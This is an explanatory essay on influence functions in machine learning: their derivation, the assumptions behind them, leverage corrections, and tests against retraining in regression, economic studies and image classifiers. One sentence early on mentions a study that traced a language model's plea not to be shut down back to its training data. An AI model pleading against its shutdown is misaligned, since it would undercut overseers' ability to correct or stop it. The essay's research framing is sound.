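# Influence functions as approximations of retraining: proxy treatments and statistical assumptions

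## What an influence function estimates and what it assumes

An influence function estimates, without retraining, how a trained model would change if one example were added to or removed from its training data. Machine learning researchers use it to study the causal effect of an example, such as a labelled photograph, a patient's record or a page of text, on the model's behaviour. That behaviour is usually the model's response to a single test case, called the query, and most researchers summarise the response by its loss, a number that rises as the prediction gets worse.

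If a classifier gets a query wrong, a few mislabelled training examples may be the cause, and developers have to find them before they can correct them. With language models, the reason for tracing an output to training data is often scientific. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) wanted to tell whether a model's plea not to be shut down repeats passages from its training text or combines many things it has learned. The output alone isn't enough to tell, because both processes can produce the same words.

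The direct method is leave-one-out retraining, which removes the example, trains the model again in the same way, and measures the difference on the query. Each test takes a whole training run, and since nobody knows beforehand which example matters, a full answer requires testing every one. The handwritten-digit classifier in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) had 55,000 training images, so testing them all would have taken 55,000 more runs. That is conceivable for a small classifier but not for a large language model. Training a frontier model now occupies tens of thousands of graphics processors, as König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026) note in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, and developers make some decisions at a scale where they can train only once.

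Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, point out that finding one example's exact effect can be NP-complete in the worst case for a neural network with several layers, meaning that no fast general algorithm is known. They add that an example's influence can depend heavily on the random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of a training run. Even 55,000 retrainings might therefore be too few. These difficulties make it appealing to estimate influence from the one model already trained.

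### From statistics to machine learning

Statisticians were the first to study this problem, in small data sets. In *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, Hampel (1974) studied what he called "essentially the first derivative of an estimator". An estimator is any rule that turns data into a number, such as the mean, or the trimmed mean, which drops the most extreme values before averaging. Hampel's derivative is the rate at which the estimate changes as an observation at a given value gets slightly more weight. As the observation gets more extreme, this rate grows without limit for the mean but levels off for the trimmed mean, which makes the trimmed mean more robust. Hampel also connected the derivative with the jackknife, an older technique that recomputes an estimate with each observation left out in turn.

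Cook (1977) wrote in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression* that a natural first step in judging how much a data point matters to a regression is to compute the fit again without it. In least-squares regression, the single full fit provides enough information to calculate the fit without each point, so no further regressions are needed. Cook also showed that a point the model fits badly does not necessarily have much influence on the fit. In one example, which used economic data for the sixteen years from 1947 to 1962, removing 1951 changed the fit most. Removing 1956 mattered much less, although that year had the largest residual (the distance between the observed and fitted values) relative to its standard error.

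Least squares is unusual in allowing such an exact shortcut. For other models, statisticians used the derivative instead, and Koh and Liang take the general formula from Cook and Weisberg's textbook *Residuals and Influence in Regression* (1982). Most of the early experiments were tiny, including one Koh and Liang mention with 24 observations and 10 parameters. Koh and Liang extended the computation to models with thousands of parameters and tens of thousands of examples, and tried it on neural networks, for which the theory gave no guarantee. Much of the later work on tracing a neural network's outputs to its training data builds on or responds to their paper.

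### The derivation

Let θ stand for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and let L(zᵢ, θ) be the loss on training example zᵢ. With N examples, training looks for the parameters that make the average loss as small as possible:

J(θ) = (1/N) · Σᵢ L(zᵢ, θ)

Now pick one example, z, and reduce its weight by an amount ε. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, write the new objective as

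Q(θ, ε) = J(θ) − ε · L(z, θ)

At ε = 0 this is the original training problem. At ε = 1/N the subtraction cancels the example's own term in the average, leaving the loss on the other N − 1 examples. That loss is still divided by N instead of N − 1, but a constant factor does not move the minimum. Removing the example therefore corresponds to one value of the continuous parameter ε. Above 1/N the example would have negative weight, and a worse prediction on it would lower the total loss being minimized.

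For each value of ε, let the response function θ(ε) be the parameters that minimise Q. Then θ(0) is the trained parameters, and θ(1/N) is the parameters that retraining without the example would produce. Training once gives only θ(0). The derivation gives the direction and speed at which θ(ε) initially changes as ε increases from 0.

At a minimum the gradient, the vector of slopes in each parameter, is zero. So along the whole curve

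∇J(θ(ε)) − ε · ∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0

This equation fixes θ(ε) without giving a formula for it. The implicit function theorem, a standard result of calculus, guarantees that near ε = 0 such an equation does define a single smooth curve, provided that a certain matrix of second derivatives has an inverse. The matrix is the Hessian of the average loss, H = ∇²J(θ(0)). It has one row and one column for each parameter, and it describes how the loss curves around the trained parameters. Differentiating the equation with respect to ε and then setting ε to zero gives

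H · θ′(0) − ∇L(z, θ(0)) = 0, and so θ′(0) = H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ(0))

That derivative is the influence of the example on the parameters, and it has two factors. The gradient ∇L(z) is the direction in which the example's own loss increases fastest, and reducing the example's weight lets the parameters move that way. The inverse Hessian corrects for what Koh and Liang call the "resistance" of the other training points. The parameters hardly shift in directions where the average loss curves steeply, because even a small move raises the loss on the other examples a good deal, but they can shift a long way in directions where the average loss is nearly flat.

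The last steps are approximations. A first-order Taylor expansion replaces the curve by its tangent line at the start:

θ(ε) ≈ θ(0) + ε · H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ(0))

Setting ε = 1/N gives estimated parameters for the model without the example. The effect on the query then follows from the chain rule, which multiplies the shift in the parameters by the slope of the query's loss:

change in the query's loss on removal ≈ (1/N) · ∇L(query)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(example)

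Both gradients and the Hessian are evaluated at the trained parameters, and the product is a single number. A positive number means that removing the example raises the query's loss, so the example was helping the model with this query, and a negative number means the opposite.

Much of the literature uses the opposite sign. Koh and Liang increase the example's weight where Bae and colleagues reduce it, so their basic quantity is −∇L(query)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(example), the rate at which the query's loss changes as the example gains weight. A recent review by Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, keeps this form, in which a positive score marks a harmful example. Both conventions use the same linear approximation, so putting a minus sign in front of the removal formula estimates the effect of adding a new example or a second copy of an old one. Grosse and colleagues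 use this relation when they ask what would happen if a passage were added to the training set, noting that, to first order, the effect is equal and opposite to that of removing it.

Suppose a model with one parameter predicts the same value every time and is trained on the five numbers 2, 4, 6, 8 and 30. If the loss is half the squared error, training yields the mean, 10, and the Hessian equals 1. The estimated effect of removing the 30 is its gradient, 10 − 30 = −20, divided by five, which moves the parameter by −4, from 10 to 6. The true mean of the remaining numbers is 5. For adding a second copy of the 30, the formula gives a shift of +4, to 14, while the true mean of the six numbers is about 13.3. The two estimated shifts are equal in size and opposite in sign, but the true shifts are −5 and about +3.3.

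Suppose the query is the value 20. The formula estimates the change in its loss as (1/5) · (−10) · (−20) = +40. The actual loss rises from 50 to 112.5, an increase of 62.5, so the estimate has the right sign but is only about two thirds of the true size. The error comes from two linear approximations, one for how the parameter changes as the weight falls and another for how the query's loss changes with the parameter. Both ignore curvature. The first approximation is more accurate for data sets of realistic size. In this model the estimated shift in the mean is (N − 1)/N of the true shift, which is four fifths for five numbers and almost all of it for a million.

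The Hessian also makes the formula hard to compute. Koh and Liang's digit classifier, a logistic regression, had 7,840 parameters, so its Hessian has some 61 million entries. The Hessian of a network with a million parameters would have a trillion. Koh and Liang avoid forming the matrix by approximating H⁻¹∇L(query) through a long series of Hessian-vector products, each of which takes about as much computation as a gradient. They can then reuse the resulting vector for every training example, computing that example's gradient and multiplying the two. The most computationally intensive step is therefore done once per query, whereas retraining has to be repeated for every example. Grosse and colleagues count this among the main computational advantages of influence functions over retraining.

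### The conditions behind the formula

Each step of the derivation used something about the model and its training. There are four conditions.

1. The loss has first and second derivatives in the parameters. Otherwise there is no Hessian to invert. Some common losses have a kink at which the derivative jumps, and so do the simple switching units in many neural networks.

2. The average loss has a single minimum, and the Hessian there has an inverse. A bowl-shaped (strictly convex) loss with positive curvature in every direction meets this condition. A network with more parameters than training examples typically does not. It has many equally good minima, with directions between them along which the loss stays level, and a level direction leaves the Hessian without an inverse.

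3. Training has reached that minimum. The derivation starts from a gradient of zero. Developers often stop earlier, to save computing time or to keep the model from fitting accidents of its training data. Away from a minimum the loss may even curve downwards in some directions, and then the meaning of the formula is unclear.

4. The change is small enough for a straight line to fit. With a large N, one example's share of the total weight is tiny, which helps. But the length of the step depends on the example's gradient and on the curvature as well, so an outlier can move the model a long way in spite of a small share.

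The fourth condition is harder to meet when the question concerns a group of examples. Koh and Liang left open how to estimate the effect of, for instance, all the patients from one hospital, because their estimate relies on the model not changing much. Adding up the individual estimates is unreliable because, according to Hammoudeh and Lowd, related examples can have a joint effect much larger than the sum of their separate effects.

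A logistic regression with a penalty on large parameters satisfies the first two conditions by construction, and the third if the optimiser runs long enough. A neural network usually violates both the second and the third. Zhu and Cangelosi describe the standard response, which is to replace the Hessian with a related, better-behaved matrix and add a small positive number to that matrix's diagonal, which is called damping. These changes make the calculation possible, but Bae and colleagues concluded that the result estimates a quantity they named the proximal Bregman response function, rather than the effect of retraining.

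König and colleagues call conditions of this kind "strong statistical assumptions". The label is a little misleading, because statistical assumptions are typically about where the data came from, for example that the observations are independent or that the errors have constant variance. None of the conditions here is of that type. The first concerns smoothness, the second and third concern optimisation (the shape of the loss and whether training reached its minimum), and the fourth concerns the accuracy of a linear approximation. Sample size enters only through 1/N, which shortens the step as the data set grows. The distinction matters in practice because the usual remedy for a statistical problem is more data, which will not make a loss with many minima convex.

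### The ideal experiment and four kinds of validity

An influence estimate is a substitute for an experiment that nobody ran. König and colleagues, at the universities of Tübingen and Vienna, offer a way to describe what such substitutes put at risk. They treat research on large models as a problem of causal inference and borrow their terms from the social sciences. The training recipe, written ψ, comprises everything the developer controls: architecture, data, optimiser, random seeds. A treatment a is a change to the recipe. The outcome y is whatever property of the finished model the researcher cares about. The effect of the treatment is then

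τ(a, y; ψ) = E[y(a) | ψ] − E[y(∅) | ψ]

where y(a) is the outcome with the change, y(∅) the outcome without it, and E an average over the random variation that remains between training runs. The ideal experiment trains many models each way and compares the averages. In the case of a single document, the treatment is its removal from the training data and the outcome is the loss on the query. The average deserves notice, because an influence function starts from one trained model, and one model may be an unusual draw.

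König and colleagues distinguish four ways a feasible study can fall short of this ideal. Statistical validity is how reliably the computed estimate measures the quantity it is meant to capture. Internal validity is whether that quantity is a real causal effect. It fails if, for instance, newer models score better because of their data but the researcher credits their architecture. External validity is whether the effect transfers to the recipe of interest, as when someone measures an effect in a small model and applies it to a large one. Construct validity is whether the treatment and outcome in the study are the ones in the research question. A researcher may lose it by fine-tuning a finished model on a document to learn about pre-training on that document.

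A less computationally demanding proxy treatment a′ can validly replace the treatment of interest a when τ(a, y; ψ) = τ(a′, y; ψ), with the outcome y and recipe ψ held fixed. Calling the two treatments similar, or noting that researchers commonly use the proxy, does not establish this equality.

König and colleagues class influence functions with methods that study a single training run and get the missing outcome from theory. In their view, influence functions reduce a data point's weight instead of removing it, which is a proxy treatment and may threaten construct validity. They add that influence functions need strong assumptions to approximate the effect, which may threaten statistical validity. They accept that the estimates accurately match leave-one-out retraining for linear and logistic regression, but hold that the assumptions fail for frontier models because the loss is far from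 convex and training is a complicated random process. They count it as an advantage that influence functions can give a separate estimate for each document, unlike methods that average across many documents in a run.

The verdict takes up only a few sentences in a survey of many research strategies, and it leaves open how its two parts relate. Taken literally, the equation for proxy treatments rules out influence functions, because slightly reducing a document's weight has a very different effect from removing it. In practice, however, users multiply the slope by 1/N, the value at which the response function gives the effect of removal. If the loss is bowl-shaped and training has reached the minimum, the slight reduction and the removal lie on the same curve, and the estimate's only error is the numerical one of ignoring the curve's bend. In the toy case, the estimate was 6 and the true value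 was 5. Including the next term of the Taylor expansion would have brought the estimate to 5.2.

When a loss has many minima, retraining from fresh initial parameters may end in a different minimum from the one the original model found, and some of the distance between the two models then has nothing to do with the missing example. The slope at the old parameters contains no information about a move to a different minimum. Adding terms to the expansion, or inverting the Hessian more exactly, would give a more precise value for the wrong quantity. Bae and colleagues use "gap" for a difference between the quantity being estimated and the one wanted, and "error" for inaccuracy in the calculation.

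The effect of slightly reducing an observation's weight can be worth measuring even when it differs from the effect of deleting the observation. Cook recognized this well before anyone applied influence functions to neural networks. In *Assessment of Local Influence* (1986), he remarked that statisticians mostly gave an observation a weight of either 0 or 1, and he examined the values in between. He plotted how the fit of a linear regression changes with the weight of each of two observations, A and B. Deleting either one changes the fit by the same amount, but the fit is far more sensitive to small reductions in B's weight. Cook's measure of sensitivity, the curvature of each curve at full weight, is about 390 times as large for B as for A.

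The right comparison depends on the question being asked. A statistician who suspects a gross recording error would have to correct or discard the observation, and so should examine the effect of deleting it. One who suspects only that a measurement is noisier than the model assumes, perhaps with twice the nominal variance, should examine moderate changes in its weight, because deletion would be a misleading proxy. The question about training data with which influence functions began concerns removal, so the slope must be justified by its agreement with actual retraining. Where the two disagree, we need to find out whether the discrepancy shrinks as the calculation is refined. The answer can differ between a regression, an image classifier and a language model. It is easiest to check in regression, where Cook's algebra gives the exact effect of every deletion with very little computation.

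## Linear and logistic regression: a case where the estimate can be checked exactly

### A mean of five numbers

The mean is the simplest least-squares fit, a regression with one parameter and no explanatory variables. The numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 have a mean of 4. Removing the 10 changes the mean to 2.5, a shift of −1.5. The influence estimate, computed as before, is the gradient 4 − 10 = −6 divided by five, which gives a predicted shift of −1.2 and a predicted mean of 2.8.

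The same method can estimate the effect of adding 10 to the data set 1, 2, 3 and 4. The gradient is 2.5 − 10 = −7.5, and a quarter of it is −1.875. Adding an example moves the parameter in the direction opposite to the gradient, so the predicted mean is 2.5 + 1.875 = 4.375, while the true mean is 4. Removing the 10 and adding it back both change the true mean by 1.5, but the estimate is too small for removal and too large for addition. Each estimate uses the slope of the mean with respect to the example's weight at the starting point, which differs from the average slope over the whole change.

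Removing both the 4 and the 10 leaves a mean of 2, but summing their estimated influences predicts 2.8, the same as for removing the 10 alone. The 4 equals the original mean, so its gradient and estimated influence are both zero. That estimate is correct when only the 4 is removed, since 1, 2, 3 and 10 also average 4. Once the 10 is gone, however, the mean is 2.5, and removing the 4 lowers it by another 0.5. Summing the exact single effects would also miss this change, since they total −1.5 and predict a mean of 2.5.

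### Leverage

The same arithmetic works for any least-squares regression. Let x be an example's feature vector and g the gradient of its loss, which is half the squared error. Let A be the sum of xxᵀ over all the examples, which is the Hessian of the total loss. Using the total instead of the average absorbs the factor 1/N. The influence estimate of the change in the parameters when the example is removed is A⁻¹g. The exact change is (A − xxᵀ)⁻¹g, because removing the example also removes its contribution to the Hessian.

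The two expressions differ only by a number. Define the example's leverage as h = xᵀA⁻¹x. Multiplying out shows that (A − xxᵀ)A⁻¹x = (1 − h)x, and g is a multiple of x, so

exact change = influence estimate / (1 − h)

Cook's shortcut for computing every deletion from a single fit uses this identity. Leverage ranges from 0 to 1 and depends only on the features. Examples whose features are unlike the others' have high leverage. The leverages add up to the number of parameters, so with ten parameters and a thousand examples the average leverage is 0.01 and the typical estimate is about 1% too small. For the mean of five numbers, every leverage is 1/5, so dividing the estimate of −1.2 by 1 − 1/5 = 0.8 gives the exact change of −1.5. For additions, the divisor is 1 + h, where h is computed from the data before the addition, and 1.875 divided by 1.25 gives the exact change of 1.5.

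At h = 0.8 the exact change is five times the estimate. Despite this error, the estimate still approximates the effect of removing the example, as the path between the two fits shows. If we remove only a fraction t of the example's weight, the exact change is t/(1 − th) times the influence estimate. With half the weight removed, the fit has moved 0.83 times the estimate, which is only a sixth of the full change.

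Adding more terms of the Taylor expansion closes the gap. The factor 1/(1 − h) equals the series 1 + h + h² + …, whose terms correspond to successive terms of the expansion. At h = 0.8, the first two terms sum to 1.8, the first ten to 4.46, and the full series to 5. The gap is therefore a numerical error, which threatens statistical validity but not construct validity.

The error can still mislead someone who uses the estimates to rank training examples, because leverage differs between examples. An example with an estimated effect of 1 and a leverage of 0.8 has a true effect of 5, while one with an estimated effect of 2 and a leverage of 0.01 has a true effect of about 2.

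### Logistic regression

Logistic regression predicts the probability ŷ that an example belongs to a given one of two classes. With a penalty on large parameters, it satisfies the convexity conditions, but it has no exact formula for deleting an example. Each example contributes ŷ(1 − ŷ)xxᵀ to the Hessian, and ŷ changes with the parameters, so the curvature at the new fit differs slightly from the curvature at the old one.

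The closest substitute is a single Newton step, which is the influence estimate with the Hessian recomputed without the deleted examples. For least squares, one Newton step gives the new fit exactly. In the example above, it divides −6, the combined gradient of the 4 and the 10, by the number of remaining examples, three, to get the correct mean of 2. For logistic regression, the step is only an approximation, but a good one, as the statistician Daryl Pregibon observed in 1981. Its drawback is that each set of deletions requires inverting a new Hessian.

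Koh and Liang tested the faster influence estimate on their digit classifier. They took a test image that the model had misclassified, selected the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence on its loss, and retrained without each one. The predicted and actual changes in loss matched closely. They still matched closely when Koh and Liang replaced the exact inverse-Hessian calculation with an approximation that randomly sampled 50,000 training images, fewer than the data set contained. Sampling a tenth as many gave noisier results but still identified the most influential images. The classifier had about seven training images per parameter, so the average leverage is below 0.15, and the least-squares formula would lead us to expect good agreement. Because Koh and Liang used the estimate itself to choose the 500 images, the test would have missed any image with a large effect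 but a small estimate.

The same paper includes a support vector machine, a linear classifier that breaks the smoothness condition because its hinge loss has a kink. Influence estimates considerably overstated the effects of removing examples, because the second derivative does not reflect how close an example lies to the kink. When Koh and Liang kept the trained weights but computed influence with a slightly smoothed loss, the estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with the results of actual retraining.

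Giordano, Stephenson and colleagues (2018) proved bounds on the approximation's error in *A Swiss Army Infinitesimal Jackknife*, whose title uses an older statistical name for the approximation. The bounds hold for finite data sets and for groups of deletions, so they give some guarantee beyond such spot checks. The error vanishes as the deleted fraction goes to zero. They argue that large data sets both increase the need for fast approximations and make them more accurate.

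The second half of that argument depends on how many parameters the model has. In *Rescaled Influence Functions*, Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025) calculated that, for least squares with n examples and d random, normally distributed features, the bounds apply to deletions of up to about n/d² examples, ignoring logarithmic factors. That limit is about 100 deletions for a million examples with 100 features, but zero for 1,800 examples with 2,048 features, a size used in several of the experiments below.

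Proofs of this kind also tend to assume that the loss has substantial curvature everywhere. Logistic loss without a penalty does not, since it flattens exponentially as the parameters grow. A penalty of strength λ adds some curvature, but the resulting bounds grow as 1/λ³, so they are large for the small penalties that predict best. *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) assumes curvature only near the point where the Newton step ends. For logistic regression with normally distributed features and n much larger than d², it gives a typical error for a single deletion of about d/n² for the Newton step and d^(3/2)/n² for the influence estimate. The shift in the parameters is of order √d/n, so the relative error of the influence estimate is about d/n, which is the average leverage. The rule from least squares therefore also holds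 here, at least in order of magnitude.

### Removing groups

A single source, such as a hospital, a crowdworker or a data supplier, contributes many training examples. In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) tried to make the estimate fail on such groups. They trained penalised logistic regressions on five data sets, covering hospital readmission, spam, photographs of dogs and fish, handwritten digits, and sentences about chemicals and diseases. For each data set, they assembled about 1,700 groups containing between 0.25% and 25% of the training examples. Some groups were random, and others combined examples with similar features, similar gradients, or large estimated influence on the same test case, in the hope that removing them together would change the model substantially. The researchers retrained the model without each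 group and compared the resulting change with the sum of the individual estimates.

The rank correlation between predicted and actual effects ranged from 0.89 to 0.99 across the data sets and the three outcomes Koh and colleagues measured: a test prediction, a test loss, and the loss on the removed examples themselves. The estimates generally had the right sign but were too small, often by a large margin. For groups whose removal lowered the test loss, the estimates were not reliably too small. Koh and colleagues plot the shortfall, which varies considerably across data sets and groups, but do not reduce it to a single figure.

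Their analysis of one special case shows how the shortfall grows with the size of the group. If a group consists of m copies of one example with leverage h, the Newton step predicts an effect on a test prediction of 1/(1 − mh) times the influence estimate. With h = 0.01, the estimate is 1% too small for one copy. The true effect is about twice the estimate for fifty copies and about ten times the estimate for ninety. The factor becomes very large when the group supplies nearly all the information about some direction in feature space, because few other examples constrain the fit in that direction. A stronger penalty limits the factor.

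The mathematics does not guarantee the high correlation. Koh and colleagues built a synthetic data set of 120 points in 60 dimensions in which, for certain pairs of points, the influence estimate and the Newton step have opposite signs. They did not explain why the estimates are so much better on real data. They also tested groups they had not constructed themselves. In a language task where 380 crowdworkers had written the training sentences, the correlation between the estimated and actual effects of removing one worker's contributions ranged from 0.77 to 0.86, depending on the genre of the test sentences. The number of sentences a worker had written did not predict that worker's influence. A data buyer who only needs to know which contributors matter most could use such estimates, but they would be a poor basis for paying contributors in proportion to their effect.

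### Dropping data from economic studies

Economists use influence estimates to find fragile conclusions. *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric* (Broderick, Giordano and Meager, 2020) estimates the most that removing a small fraction of the data, such as 1%, could change a study's result. Trying every subset is impractical because there are over a billion ways to choose 4 observations from 400, which would take 33 years at one second per analysis. The method instead computes each observation's influence on the result, sorts the scores, and adds up the largest ones in the direction that would overturn the conclusion.

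The analyst can then rerun the analysis once without the listed observations. If the conclusion reverses, the study is fragile even if the estimates were inaccurate, because the rerun actually removes the observations and the estimates only determine which ones to remove.

In a randomised trial of microcredit in Mexico with about 16,500 observations, Broderick and her co-authors found a single observation whose removal changes the sign of the average effect on household profit. *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (Huang, Burt and colleagues, 2024) cites the same work as finding that deleting 15 households produces a statistically significant effect of the opposite sign. In a study of the Oregon Medicaid experiment, removing less than 1% of the data changed the sign of the effect on some health outcomes. Other published results withstood the removal of 5% or 10% of the data.

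Standard errors do not measure this fragility, because they shrink as the sample grows while the effect of dropping a fixed percentage of the data does not. If the influence scores follow a normal distribution, dropping the worst 1% of observations moves the estimate by about 0.027σ, where σ is the noise level. The margin of a 95% confidence interval is 1.96σ/√N, so beyond roughly 5,400 observations the deletion moves the estimate by more than the margin of error. This can happen in a correctly specified model with no outliers.

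The policy implications of a reversal are less clear. The economists worry that a result may not hold for a somewhat different population, and deleting the least favourable 1% of the data is a deliberately pessimistic proxy for such a change. Broderick and colleagues therefore advise against discarding fragile results and suggest treating them as less widely applicable.

Rankings of language models can be just as sensitive. On Chatbot Arena, users choose the better of two anonymous answers, and the site turns these votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a form of logistic regression. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) found that removing two votes, 0.003% of those in its dataset, made the top two models, both versions of GPT-4, swap places. In both votes, a user had preferred a much weaker model to the version that moved into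 first place.

A study that passes the check may still be fragile. Huang and colleagues give an example with a thousand points scattered around a line of slope −1 and a single point at one million on both axes. The full fit has a slope of nearly +1, and deleting the distant point restores −1. The influence method selects a different point and predicts no change of sign. It misses the outlier because the outlier pulls the line so close to itself that its residual, and therefore its influence score, is almost zero. The exact formula divides that score by 1 − h, where h is the point's leverage. Because h is almost 1, the result is a change of about −2.

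Correcting for leverage does not help when several outliers hide one another's effects, a problem statisticians call masking. In another simulation, ten points lie far from a thousand others and change the slope from −0.99 to 0.52. Removing one of the ten barely changes the slope while the other nine remain, so even the exact effects of single deletions add up to far less than the effect of removing all ten. The same failure occurred with real data, in a regression of one gene's activity on another's across 65,539 measurements. Deleting 172 of them changes the sign of the slope, but neither the influence method nor the sum of exact single deletions detected that the sign could change, even when up to 656 deletions were allowed.

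Greedy removal was the one remedy that never failed in Huang and colleagues' tests. It deletes the point with the largest exact effect, refits the model, and repeats. Each deletion reveals the influence of points that the deleted one had been masking. On a simulated data set of 75,000 observations and 50 variables, greedy removal took 76 seconds, compared with 0.03 seconds for the influence method. An adversary can construct data on which it fails, but Huang and colleagues found no realistic case. For an ordinary regression, a more reliable answer is worth a minute of computing, but refitting after every deletion is much less attractive for a model that takes days to train.

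### When leverage is high everywhere

High leverage is limited to a few outliers only when examples far outnumber parameters. The leverages in an unpenalised regression sum to the number of parameters, so a model with half as many parameters as examples has an average leverage of 0.5, and its typical influence estimate is about half the true effect. *Newfluence* (Zou, Auddy and colleagues, 2025) studies the case where the numbers of examples and parameters grow together in a fixed ratio, so that more data does not make the estimates more accurate. In its simulation of penalised logistic regression with 500 examples and 1,000 parameters, the classical estimates of influence on new test cases were clearly off, while a corrected formula that is similarly simple to compute came much closer to the true values.

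In *Rescaled Influence Functions*, Rubinstein and Hopkins use the leverage formula to correct each example's influence estimate, dividing it by 1 − h. For logistic regression, h is ŷ(1 − ŷ)xᵀH⁻¹x, where H is the Hessian of the total loss. The result is the Newton step for deleting that example alone. To estimate the effect of a group, they add up the corrected values, which avoids a new matrix inversion for each group. As with ordinary influence functions, the most influential set consists of the examples with the largest individual scores, so it is easy to find.

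They compared the methods on five classification tasks using images, email and sound, with groups of 0.1% to 5% of the training data. The number of features ranged from a fifth of the number of examples to more than the number of examples. Plain influence estimates typically understated the retrained results by a wide margin, while the rescaled ones were close in nearly every case. The two methods agreed when examples greatly outnumbered features or when the penalty was strong, as the formula implies. They also added a car image, mislabelled as a truck, to the training set. The plain estimate understated how much removing this image would change the prediction for it, which matters when looking for poisoned data.

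The correction also offers an answer to the question Koh and colleagues left open. If most examples in a data set have similar leverage, the plain estimates are all too small by a similar factor, which preserves their ranking. If leverage differs between groups, the ranking should be less accurate, as it was in a task separating cats from dogs. In that task, the relation between estimated and actual effects depended on how the groups were chosen, and some groups with larger estimates had smaller actual effects. A high rank correlation on one collection of groups is therefore weak evidence about a collection chosen differently.

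Adding up corrected single effects still ignores interactions within a group, including the effect of having fewer examples left. Rubinstein and Hopkins therefore multiply the sum by n/(n − k) when k of n examples are removed. In tests with randomly chosen deletions on synthetic data and film reviews, this doubly rescaled estimate was about as accurate as the full Newton step and clearly better than the singly rescaled one, especially for large groups. The factor suits large data sets, but in the five-number example it overshoots. It turns the combined shift of −1.5 into −2.5 and predicts a mean of 1.5, while the sum without the factor predicts 2.5, so both miss the true value of 2 by the same amount. A factor that depends only on the size of the group also doesn't solve masking.

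All these corrections rely on the loss having one minimum, so that a better approximation must come closer to what retraining would produce. König and colleagues accept that influence functions match retraining for linear and logistic regression. This holds for the plain formula when leverage is low, and for corrected formulas over a wider range. When the loss has several minima, the theorem in *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* still shows, under its local conditions, that the loss on the reduced data set has a minimum near the end of the Newton step, but it does not show that training will find that minimum.

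## Small image classifiers: tests against retraining without one example

### A network with 2,616 parameters

In 2017, Koh and Liang tested the estimate on a small convolutional network, although the guarantees available for regression do not extend to neural networks. This type of image classifier applies the same filters to every part of a picture. Because they had to retrain the network many times, they limited it to 2,616 parameters and used only a tenth of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The network had not converged after 500,000 steps, and another 500,000 steps on the full training set lowered the training loss from 0.14 to 0.12. The loss also did not curve upwards in every direction, so they added damping of 0.01.

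They picked a digit that the network had misclassified and found the 100 training images with the largest estimated influence on its loss. They removed each image in turn, trained the network for 30,000 more steps from its existing parameters, and recorded the change in the digit's loss. The Pearson correlation between the predicted and actual changes, which measures how closely they follow a straight line, was 0.86.

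Continuing from the trained parameters is called a warm start. A cold start would return to the original random parameters and repeat the whole run without the image. In a network, the two can end in different minima, and 30,000 steps, or 6% of the original run, are unlikely to move the parameters far. Koh and Liang therefore showed that the estimate can predict the result of a short continuation of training without an image, but they did not test whether it predicts the result of a cold start.

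Because the network had not converged, part of each measured change came from the extra training. Koh and Liang explain in an appendix why the correlation could still be high. Near a minimum, one Newton step after reweighting an example moves the parameters by an amount that is the same for every example, plus an amount that the influence estimate tracks. A shift common to all examples does not affect the correlation.

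### Larger and deeper networks

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) wrote in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* that some researchers believed influence functions worked for deep networks in general. Basu et al. pointed out that Koh and Liang's small network was one of very few successful cases, and tested how far the success extended. Like Koh and Liang, they used warm starts as the ground truth, usually running them for about 6% of the original number of training steps.

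Basu and colleagues began with Iris, a data set of 150 flowers from three species, each with four measurements. A network for this task is small enough for its exact Hessian to be inverted, which rules out errors from approximating the inverse. The query was the test flower with the highest loss. For a network with one hidden layer of five units, the rank correlation between estimated and actual effects was 0.97 with weight decay (a penalty on large parameters) and 0.51 without it. Widening the hidden layer from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and networks with eight layers also had much lower correlations than shallow ones. The loss curved more steeply in the deeper networks, and they suggested that this made the linear approximation less accurate. In one test, stronger weight decay reduced the curvature and raised the correlation from 0.47 to 0.72.

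Next they trained a network like Koh and Liang's on a tenth of MNIST. With weight decay, they confirmed that influence estimates matched retraining well for the 100 most influential images. The match was much worse for 100 images at the 30th percentile of influence. It also varied by test digit, with rank correlations from 0.38 to 0.92. Koh and Liang had reported results for one test digit and only for the most influential images, where the method does best.

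Basu and colleagues then tested standard architectures, from LeNet, with 44,000 parameters, to ResNet-50, with about 25 million in its ImageNet version. For each network, they removed the 40 most influential training images one at a time. The table gives the rank correlations for the test image with the highest loss and for one with a median loss. CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs in ten classes.

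| Network | MNIST, highest loss | MNIST, median loss | CIFAR-10, highest loss | CIFAR-10, median loss | CIFAR-10, highest loss, no weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.87 | 0.82 | – | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.09 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| VGG14 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.64 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.69 |
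| ResNet-50 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.14 |

Correlations fall most clearly with network size on MNIST. Basu and colleagues suggest that the larger networks do better on CIFAR-10 because they have less spare capacity there. Weight decay, which helped strongly on Iris, does not help consistently here. On CIFAR-10 it raised the correlations for LeNet and ResNet-50, but the other three networks had higher correlations without it. Small differences in the table mean little, because each correlation is computed from only 40 images. With that sample size, a rank correlation of 0.42 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.1 to 0.65. This is precise enough to distinguish the small network from ResNet-50 on MNIST, but not to rank neighbouring rows.

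On ImageNet, with 1.2 million training photographs, the correlations for two test images were below 0.15. Basu and colleagues also doubted the ground truth here. When they trained the network for two more passes through the data without removing any images, the loss on one test image fell by 0.679. A change that large from extra training alone could easily hide the effect of removing one photograph. They proposed removing groups of images instead.

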